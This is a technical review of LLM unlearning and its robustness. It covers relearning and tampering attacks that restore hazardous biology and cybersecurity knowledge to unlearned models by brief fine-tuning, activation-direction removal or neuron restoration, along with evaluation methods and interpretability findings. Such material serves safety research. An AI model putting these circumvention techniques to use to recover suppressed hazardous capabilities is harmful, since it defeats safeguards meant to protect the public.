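Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks with almost no changes. The original code for representation noising presented the attacker's data in the same order every time, so they shuffled it and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. They also ran three of the TAR attacks five times each. The TAR paper had reported biology accuracy near guessing after two of these attacks and about 45% after the third. In the new runs, the best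 result for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama-3.

The measured robustness also depended on details of the attack code. The original attack on representation noising computed its loss on the prompts and padding (blank tokens that fill up short examples) as well as on the answers. When Qi and colleagues used a standard training library and computed the loss only on the answers, the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. They also found that 75.3% of the test examples appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so the original results are weak evidence of how well the defence works on unseen questions.

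TAR's loss curves suggest why it had sometimes withstood retraining. Gradients were enormous at the start, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the first few updates changed the weights so much that the model broke. With smaller updates at the start, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected cross-entropy because the attacker's loss jumped early and then fell, but the resistance of the model they trained with entropy seems to have depended on an early jump too.

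Two further experiments suggest that RepNoise and TAR suppress material rather than remove it. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and training the TAR model on its own retain set largely restored its biology score, though neither dataset should contain the missing material. The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored above 45% without any retraining when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and extracted the answers from the full responses.

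### The reply and the revised results

Tamirisa and colleagues traced two of these problems to mistakes in their own work. Some instruction data in their retain set contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so the retain loss had preserved knowledge they wanted to remove. After they cleaned the data and trained a new model, changing the question format no longer raised its score. Qi and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the new model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

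The second mistake was that a software library had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After this was corrected, results at 1,000 steps varied with the data order, but results up to 500 steps remained consistent. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

It reports 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, most of them 500 steps long and each repeated with three seeds. In the table, the RMU and TAR columns give WMDP accuracy before retraining and the average afterwards. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard, before and after TAR:

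| Subject | WMDP, original model | RMU | TAR | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

For biology, the relearning gap is 7 points for TAR and 34 for RMU. But TAR lowers scores on unrelated subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points, several times as much as RMU does.

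An average can also hide complete failures. If 22 of the 26 biology attacks left accuracy at 28% and the other four restored it to 70%, the mean would be 34.5%. Qi and colleagues make this objection to the first version of the TAR paper, in which 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two attacks trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights, and those two largely broke the defence. The revised paper still reports uneven resistance to that kind of attack, and to some learning rates that were not used in TAR's training.

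The low scores after retraining don't show that TAR removed the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when an attack fails to restore the hazardous knowledge, the attacked model also does badly on everything else. In one experiment, they skipped random mapping and applied only the second stage. The attacks were supposed to restore the model's biology knowledge, but its biology score fell from 47.3% before retraining to an average of 35.5% after it. This fits Qi and colleagues' explanation that retraining breaks the model.

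Breaking the model would still be useful protection if an attacker couldn't avoid it. However, ordinary users could also ruin their model by fine-tuning it on data that happens to include forget-set text. Clean data seems to cause less of a problem. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only two points.

TAR also has a version for protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models to comply with harmful requests and then tried jailbreaks on them. The jailbreaks succeeded least often with TAR, at 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training and 84.8% for circuit breakers. However, the TAR model scored only 6.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

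### A worst-case nudge to the weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does without simulated fine-tuning. It asks how much a small change to the weights could undo the unlearning, and trains the model to withstand the worst such change. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the objective as

min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ) }

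The nudge δ is a change to all the weights, and its total length can't exceed ρ. Since the forget loss is low when the model handles the forget set badly, the nudge that raises it most is the most helpful one for a retrainer. For small ρ, this nudge points along the gradient g of the forget loss:

δ = ρ · g / ‖g‖

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the forget loss is g = (3, 4), and ρ = 0.01. The gradient has length 5, so the nudge is δ = (0.006, 0.008), and it raises the forget loss by about 0.05. In general the loss rises by about ρ‖g‖, so SAM roughly amounts to adding a penalty on the steepness of the forget loss. Each update needs two gradients, one to find the nudge and one at the nudged weights, so SAM takes far less compute than TAR.

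Fan and colleagues combined SAM with NPO on Zephyr-7B and retrained the model on a few examples from the biology forget set. They also tried four other ways of flattening the loss. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy for SAM and two of these, one that averages the loss over random nudges and one that averages the weights from different points in training:

| Method | Before retraining | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
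|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random nudges | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with averaged weights | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

SAM slowed recovery at least as much as any of the other four methods in every test. But with 60 examples, it reduced the relearning gap only from 37 points to 29. Both NPO models had also lost much of their general ability. They scored 44% on MMLU without SAM and 42% with it, compared with about 58% for the original Zephyr.

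In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues got weaker results from SAM. They tested it alongside several unlearning losses on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining each model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. SAM slightly narrowed the relearning gap in some settings, but the benefit was inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability.

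The size of the nudge, ρ, may be part of the reason. Fan and colleagues set it to 0.01, having found that 0.001 helped little and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. An optimiser that shifts each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 in one step moves the model a distance of about 0.84, or 84 times ρ. Nearly all of retraining therefore happens outside the region that SAM protects, and any lasting benefit depends on the loss staying flat further out. Fan and colleagues' plots show a flatter loss around the SAM model, but they follow two random directions, whereas a retrainer follows the gradient.

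### Attackers outside the sample

TAR minimises an average loss over the attacks that its developers simulate, but an attacker needs only one attack that works and can try repeatedly. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, the chance of at least one success in five independent runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The defence would look strong in a single test but would probably fail against someone willing to run the attack five times.

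Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments show that TAR's protection depends heavily on which attacks are simulated during training. An attack that trained first on retain text and then on forget text broke earlier versions of TAR, so they added it to the simulated attacks. Average biology accuracy after this kind of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses once they find them. However, the earlier versions had also been trained on a varied set of simulated attacks, and they had little protection against a simple combination of two familiar kinds of training.

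TAR's simulated attackers only fine-tune the model, but some real attackers won't train it at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than retraining takes.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which attacks a defence covers, as is done when safes are certified. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for TAR would have to specify the kind of fine-tuning, the number of steps and the number of attempts. It should also include the worst result, and preferably results from throughout the attack, since a model that looks broken after 200 steps may recover by 1,000. *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, tracks both safety and general ability throughout retraining.

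Such a rating would hold only until someone found a better attack. Tamirisa and colleagues could patch TAR against the two-part attack because they discovered it before release. Copies already downloaded remain vulnerable to any attack discovered later.

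## Retraining on some facts and testing on others

When an unlearned model is retrained on the forget text, any rise in accuracy mixes recovered knowledge with new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated the two by retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on the rest. If the model recovers facts that can't be inferred from the ones it was retrained on, those facts must still have been in the weights.

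### The held-out relearning test

Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had read about it would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the date if the weights afterwards no longer depend on which year is right. In terms of mutual information,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to get the answers back:

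1. Pick facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, and split them at random into a large set T and a small set V.
2. Unlearn T and V together.
3. Retrain the model on T.
4. Ask it about V.

Unlearning treats T and V alike. If unlearning only taught the model a general habit of withholding such facts, retraining on T can undo this and bring back V too. If it removed the facts, T contains nothing that could restore V. Experimenters can therefore retrain for much longer than in tests where the retraining data might reveal the answers.

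Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. There were four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts to unlearn | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events of the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Groups of subjects with little in common, four for T and one for V | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
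| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for randomly generated names | Fine-tuning by the experimenters |

They tested gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer (RIA), which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options as facts. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a model that has lost a fact should fail in either format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5%.

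### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Retraining on multiple-choice questions can improve a model's answers simply through practice, so Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, but this figure includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 75% after retraining, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 41 of 50 points, or 82%. By either measure, most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

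On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger weakened RMU's retain loss until the model's accuracy on the retain questions had dropped to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so the retain loss was not the reason they could be recovered. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. Against representation noising, retraining with settings found by a wider search did as well as fine-tuning the original model.

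On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and RIA. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after Deeb and Roger trained it on T, so a recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Gradient difference and RIA only hid facts learned in pretraining, but they seem to have erased facts that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

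An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too, but a few names in that dataset appeared more than once with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the experimenters replaced them and the result changed. Random Birthdays is also the only dataset of its kind in the study. Still, the corrected result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which use invented authors that a model can know only from fine-tuning. A method that erases facts about them may only hide what a model learned in pretraining.

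### Where the inference could fail

The argument depends on T teaching the model nothing about V. For the random birthdays, the score of 31.2% confirms this. For facts from pretraining, the equivalent check would need a model pretrained without them, and such models are rare. Feng and colleagues found carry-over between questions about invented authors, which is a worry for WMDP because the longest option is often right. Years is safer. For example, the options for when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so neither their length nor a rough sense of the period reveals the answer.

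T and V also share a format. This can help the model express a date it already stores, but it can't supply the date, so the conclusion about the weights still holds. However, the 88% is weaker evidence of what retraining would achieve without a closely matching set of questions.

Low accuracy on V is harder to interpret than high accuracy, because unlearning may have hidden each fact separately instead of removing it. To test a difficult case, Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so unlearning had to hide particular people's dates rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy was then 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. The first half of the layers still held the hidden birthdays, and retraining on T quickly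 raised accuracy on them to 83%. The test can therefore detect selective hiding, but Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the model. It is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Unlearning in stages

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, set out to make hiding more selective. They suspected that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, which would explain why retraining on any part of the set restores the rest. Their method splits the forget set into parts, or folds, and unlearns them cumulatively. With three folds, it works like this:

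1. Unlearn A, with B and C in the retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B, with C in the retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C.

The first stage has to add a mechanism that suppresses A without affecting B or C. The second stage adds one that suppresses A and B, and the third adds one that suppresses A, B and C. Retraining on C should then undo only the third mechanism and leave A and B hidden. Retraining on A should undo all three mechanisms, since each of them suppresses A.

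Qian and colleagues applied this to RMU and SimNPO on Zephyr-7B. Each cell gives WMDP accuracy on the tested fold after retraining on multiple-choice questions, then after retraining on raw text:

| Retrained on, tested on | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | 43%, 50% | 26%, 36% | 52%, 55% | 42%, 47% |
| B, A | 41%, 48% | 31%, 44% | 54%, 52% | 42%, 45% |
| A, B | 41%, 45% | 40%, 49% | 47%, 45% | 41%, 35% |
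| A, C | 45%, 49% | 50%, 54% | 50%, 54% | 41%, 40% |

Layered RMU blocked recovery in only one direction, as predicted. After retraining on questions from C, accuracy on A was close to guessing, but retraining on A restored accuracy on B and C about as much as it did without layering, or more. Layered SimNPO limited recovery in both directions, though accuracy stayed well above guessing.

For models unlearned with RMU, retraining on raw text raised accuracy more than retraining on questions did. The gap was about 5 points for ordinary RMU, and about 10 points for layered RMU when the retrainer used a later fold to try to recover an earlier one. If the text covers more facts than the questions do, some of this gap could come from new learning. For SimNPO, the format made little difference.

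With layered unlearning, a model could do well on the held-out test without losing any of the facts. In Qian and colleagues' explanation, the facts in A stay in the weights behind a mechanism that retraining on C doesn't reach. They split the folds at random, so someone retraining on a random sample of the forget set would probably have some of A and could undo all three mechanisms. More folds would put barriers between smaller groups of facts, but the method would then have to separate every pair of folds, and it already needs careful tuning at each stage.

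### Five or ten documents

A retrainer may have far less than four fifths of the forget set. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retrained Zephyr-7B models on as few as five examples. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which they used to train the model to refuse questions on hazardous topics. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology:

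| Method | Before retraining | 5 forget examples | 10 retain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Ten examples can't teach a model enough biology to raise its score by 30 points, so nearly all of the knowledge behind that gain must have survived unlearning. The examples came from the WMDP retain set, which covers harmless material in neighbouring fields. The paper's abstract calls them unrelated, which is true with respect to the test questions but not to biology. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

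Łucki and colleagues also recovered answers without changing any weights, which rules out new learning. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the main direction in which they differed at each layer, and removed it while the model was running. This raised the RMU model's biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the original's, NPO's to 45.1% and DPO's to 50.7%. RMU was the easiest to reverse, although it had looked the most thorough when they tried to read answers from its intermediate activations. On this evidence, they see little practical difference between unlearning and training a model to refuse.

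NPO held out better, but it had also done more damage. It lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* gives the broadest comparison of methods on a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The experimenters ran eleven attacks on each unlearned model. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for the original model and seven of the eight methods, with the best result from each group of attacks:

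| Method | Before attacks | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

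Before the attacks, circuit breakers offered the best balance between forgetting and general ability, but afterwards they scored 66%. Only TAR still scored close to random guessing, and its model could barely hold a conversation. Some of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers from the forget set, so the scores after the attacks may include some new learning. There was little time for it, though, since sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods.

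These results also matter for models whose weights stay private. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best of the five prompt attacks, and the two tended to succeed on the same models. A developer could therefore use the amount fine-tuning recovers as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might recover.

### Public text on the same subject

Someone with none of the forget set can still find public articles on the subject and retrain on those. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took 15 WMDP questions, collected public articles related to each and had a language model write general background paragraphs from them. They checked that the paragraphs answered none of the test questions. They then retrained unlearned Zephyr models on this text and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. In the runs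 that unlearned with low-rank adapters, the model averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Retraining raised the average score from 1.09 to 5.20 for models unlearned with gradient difference and from 1.00 to 5.08 for those unlearned with NPO.

A higher score here means a more relevant and better-written answer. Because the unlearned models had been producing garbled text, a model that resumed writing fluent but mistaken biology would also score higher, so these scores probably overstate how much knowledge returned.

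Hu and colleagues ran cleaner tests that looked for a specific name. They unlearned Harry Potter material from Llama-2-7B, then retrained it on passages from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could again name the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. In tests of this kind, retraining after brief unlearning recovered the missing name or book title more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. More retraining didn't always help, and in the tests on invented authors the success rate fell after 40 steps.

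To see why text that lacks the answer can restore it, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony". The model began to say "Mark" again, although "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the retraining data. How often it did so depended on how often the pair had appeared in each original list:

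| Retraining | 1 copy of the pair | 3 copies | 5 copies | 7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Their explanation is that losses such as gradient ascent lower the probability of each token but leave the links between tokens intact. Once "Anthony" is likely again, its link to "Mark" makes "Mark" likely too. If so, facts with many strong links to ordinary knowledge, including much of virology, would be especially easy to restore from public text.

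Recovery also depends on how the experimenters test for it. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences on the forgotten subject. Picking the right option is less useful to an attacker than a written explanation, so a high WMDP score after retraining doesn't always mean the model has regained the full capability.

### Unrelated data and familiar sentences

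*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) compared retraining on samples of the forget set with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks: school mathematics, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both kinds of training brought back hazardous knowledge, but retraining on forget-set samples brought back more.

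Among methods not designed to resist retraining, those with a loss on the logits, such as NPO and SimNPO, generally resisted retraining on forget-set samples better than RMU and circuit breakers did. But RMU resisted training on the unrelated tasks better than NPO. This makes sense if RMU works like a backdoor that forget-set vocabulary triggers. Mathematics problems rarely contain that vocabulary, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

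NPO's resistance to training on forget-set samples is less impressive given the damage it does to the model. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU preserved general multiple-choice accuracy about equally, but NPO did much worse on tasks where the model has to write out its answer. NPO had unlearned by collapsing the logits, which makes a model harder to use for anything. Adding sharpness-aware minimization to NPO improved resistance to both kinds of training, as did TAR, but latent adversarial training gave RMU no consistent benefit.

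How far data counts as unrelated depends partly on its wording. Yoon and colleagues, who restored authors' names by training on questions about different authors, measured how alike two sentences look as

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The questions asking for other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions. Questions asking for other details about the right authors averaged only 0.23, and training on them restored much less of the forgotten information. In the unlearned model, the questions about names also produced activations and gradients closer to those of the forgotten questions, so training on them moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have.

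One possible remedy is to paraphrase the forget set in many different ways before unlearning it. Yoon and colleagues found that this reduced recovery, made forgetting faster and did less damage to general ability.

It also helps explain why the held-out relearning test recovers so much. The questions in T and V follow the same template, so a retrainer with T already has the right sentence form. But sentence form can't fully explain the recovery, because Qian and colleagues recovered more from RMU with raw text than with multiple-choice questions, even though raw text looks less like the test. The retraining data may need to resemble the text used for unlearning instead, but Deeb and Roger's results fit this explanation poorly. They unlearned with plain sentences and still recovered more by retraining on multiple-choice questions than on sentences.

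### When the relearning gap misleads

A small relearning gap can mean that a method removed knowledge, that it never suppressed much, or that it wrecked the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from September 2026, includes examples of the last two. After retraining each model on the same 50 forget documents for about 65 steps, the experimenters measured accuracy again. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on MMLU subjects unrelated to either hazard:

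| Method | WMDP biology | Unrelated MMLU subjects | Relearning gap, biology and cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 61.4% → 64.6% | 30.2 points |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% → 64.6% | 27.4 points |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 60.8% → 65.1% | 17.3 points |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 64.7% | 15.9 points |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 24.0% → 25.7% | 0.2 points |
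| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% | 0.0 points |

Adaptive RMU and RMU had the lowest biology scores before retraining and recovered the most. NPO and SimNPO started from higher scores, but all four methods returned almost to the original score, so the larger recovery doesn't mean that Adaptive RMU and RMU resist retraining less. Xiao and colleagues note that recovery on the held-out test also depends on the starting score. They recommend comparing accuracy after retraining, preferably between models that had forgotten equally well beforehand. In such a comparison, adding their own method, minor component unlearning, still reduced recovery.

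Part of what retraining recovered was harmless knowledge that unlearning had damaged as a side effect. Adaptive RMU had lowered accuracy on a small set of harmless computer-security questions from 75% to 30%, and retraining on the forget documents brought it back to 75%. Retraining also raised accuracy on harmless biology questions from 47.5% to 77.5%.

The gradient ascent and gradient difference models barely recovered because they no longer worked. But a collapsed model may still contain the knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also reduced hazardous and general knowledge to about the level of guessing, but the same retraining restored 16.5 points of the hazardous knowledge. On Qwen3-32B, most of the gaps were close to zero because nearly every method had failed to unlearn anything with these settings, and RMU left the biology score at 83%.

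TRIAGE also offers a way to spot collapse without retraining. For each weight, it measures how steeply the loss on each text changes with that weight, squares this slope, and averages the squares over a set of texts. It then compares these averages before and after unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed them by 7.1% for forget text and 0.2% for Wikipedia text, while gradient ascent changed them by 4.2% and 15.3%. A large change on Wikipedia text suggests that low recovery may reflect a broken model. Larger changes on forget text tended to go with more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across eleven models, so a large change on forget text does not indicate lasting removal.

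The most encouraging recent result comes from *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), which changes the optimiser instead of the loss. Its updates treat each weight matrix as a whole, whereas standard ones scale every weight separately. The researchers retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how short a prefix the model needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. With every loss tested, retraining recovered less after unlearning with the new updates. The forgotten answers returned sharply after RMU with standard updates, while models unlearned using NPO with the new updates stayed close to a model that had never trained on the forget set, even as retraining continued. However, making such a comparison model takes little compute only when the facts come from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found those facts much easier to erase.

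## What 23 unlearned models look like inside

Retraining can show that an unlearned model still had the knowledge, but not what kept it out of the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for the cause in the neurons of 23 public models, all unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They posted the work on Anthropic's alignment blog on 23 November 2026. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

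### Two ways to score an answer

The cybersecurity part has 1,987 questions. The usual scoring method gives the model a question with four lettered options and takes the letter with the highest logit as its answer. By this measure, some of the 23 models did little better than guessing.

The second method drops the letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the texts of the four answers. On a harmless question, such as which port HTTPS uses by default, an unlearned model might give each letter a probability of about 0.25. Without the letters, it might give "443" a probability of 0.04, "80" 0.02 and the other two less. All four probabilities are low, but the right answer has the highest. Choosing a letter takes the extra step of matching an answer to its letter, and unlearning can break that step even when the model still gives the right answer's text the highest probability.

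In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. A model could do this without any knowledge of cybersecurity, by using clues in the wording and guessing. Suppose the original model got 50 questions out of 100 right, 20 of them only because the wording gave the answer away. A model that had lost all its cybersecurity knowledge but could still use those clues would get the same 20 right, plus about a quarter of the other 30 by chance, which is more than half of the 50. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could answer nearly a third of WMDP's biology questions from the options alone. The experiments on individual neurons are therefore better evidence than the count of 14.

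### Noise that cybersecurity text sets off

A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of each unlearned model with the same neurons in the original model and found two main patterns.

The methods that do best on the standard test work like a backdoor. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly on cybersecurity text as they did before, but stay weak on other text. A neuron that used to add 0.1 times its vector might now add 5 times that vector. The extra vectors are noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer without deleting the knowledge it uses. Dang and colleagues had reached a similar view of RMU by putting a forget-set word into harmless questions.

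The test may explain why the most successful methods work this way. It asks about many facts that the forget set doesn't contain, so a method that erased exactly the facts in the forget set would leave the model able to answer the other questions, and its score would stay high. A mechanism that responds to cybersecurity vocabulary lowers the score on all the questions. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly erased the information might do badly on today's tests. If so, a developer who picks the method with the lowest WMDP score is favoring methods that react to vocabulary over methods that erase information.

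### An answer blocked near the output

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR produced the other pattern, in which the answer seems to form in the middle layers and the last layers then suppress it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the suppression comes from neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. They now fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or hundreds of times with TAR.

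Suppose such a neuron used to fire at 0.2, and each unit of firing lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.4. It then lowered the logit by 0.08, which hardly mattered. At 50 times the strength, it fires at 10 and lowers the logit by 4, which in the earlier example would put "Paris" well below both "Lyon" and "London". Because the neuron fires on everything, it also damages the model's output on text unrelated to cybersecurity. This fits the poor results of gradient difference and TAR in conversation tests, and NPO's trouble with tasks where the model must write out its answer.

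The figure for TAR may also explain the very large early gradients that Qi and colleagues suspected of breaking the model when they retrained it. The gradient for the vector a neuron adds is proportional to how strongly the neuron fires, so if the neuron fires 300 times as strongly, the gradient is 300 times as large, other things being equal. Any given change to that vector also has 300 times the effect on the output.

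### Restoring a few dozen neurons

A model of this size has about 460,000 neurons (Zephyr-7B, for example, has 32 layers of 14,336). When Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen neurons in some of the unlearned models to their state before unlearning, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The small number matters because a single fact usually depends on more neurons than that. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the two researchers switched neurons off until a model got a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, this took between 44 and 273 neurons. If unlearning had erased the answers to hundreds of questions, a few dozen neurons could hardly have restored many of them. They could if, in the unlearned model, they were blocking answers that other neurons still supply.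 *Erase or Hide?* (2025) similarly finds that other common unlearning methods create neurons that mask the target knowledge by counting against the right answer.

The companion post also shows why it is hard to erase a fact cleanly. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to answers about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so deleting its vector would weaken both pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost a fact may also give a wrong answer in its place. When the researchers disabled the neurons behind the model's knowledge of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez.

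Unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a single overall direction. In another test, Shone and Dunlap removed that direction from models unlearned with CUT, the early version of RMU, and with another method called K-FADE. The right answer then came first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. A model at 32% to 47% fails the majority test, so the count of 14 probably leaves out some models that also had hidden answers.

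This test has no reported control. Removing a random direction from thousands would presumably do almost nothing, so a more useful control would be to remove the corresponding direction from a model that had never learned the answers. Still, the result agrees with an earlier paper, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which restored much of an RMU model's lost accuracy by cancelling the vector that RMU had added.

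These results don't measure whether the models could help someone carry out an attack, and, as Inc. Russia notes, they don't prove that complete removal is impossible. But Shone and Dunlap think a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set doesn't list. They suggest keeping such knowledge separate from the start of training.

### What hidden states keep when logits change

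The models that block an answer near the output are an example of a more general gap between what a model's last activation reveals and what its output reveals. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap with two bounds on mutual information, a minimum for how much the last activation h reveals about the sensitive answer S and a maximum for how much the output token reveals about S.

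The argument starts from a direction v in activation space that the unembedding ignores. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. If moving h one unit along v adds 2 to every logit, the output doesn't change at all. Let ε be the furthest that any token's logit departs from such an equal shift. Suppose also that each possible answer moves h along v by its own average amount. Then

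I(S; h) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; output | context) ≤ ε² · V

V is the variance of those average amounts. N is their entropy power, another measure of spread, which equals V when the amounts are normally distributed. τ² is the variance of the noise along v. With V = N = 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the activation carries at least 0.80 nats of information about the answer, and the output at most 0.0004. For comparison, learning which of four equally likely options is right gives 1.39 nats.

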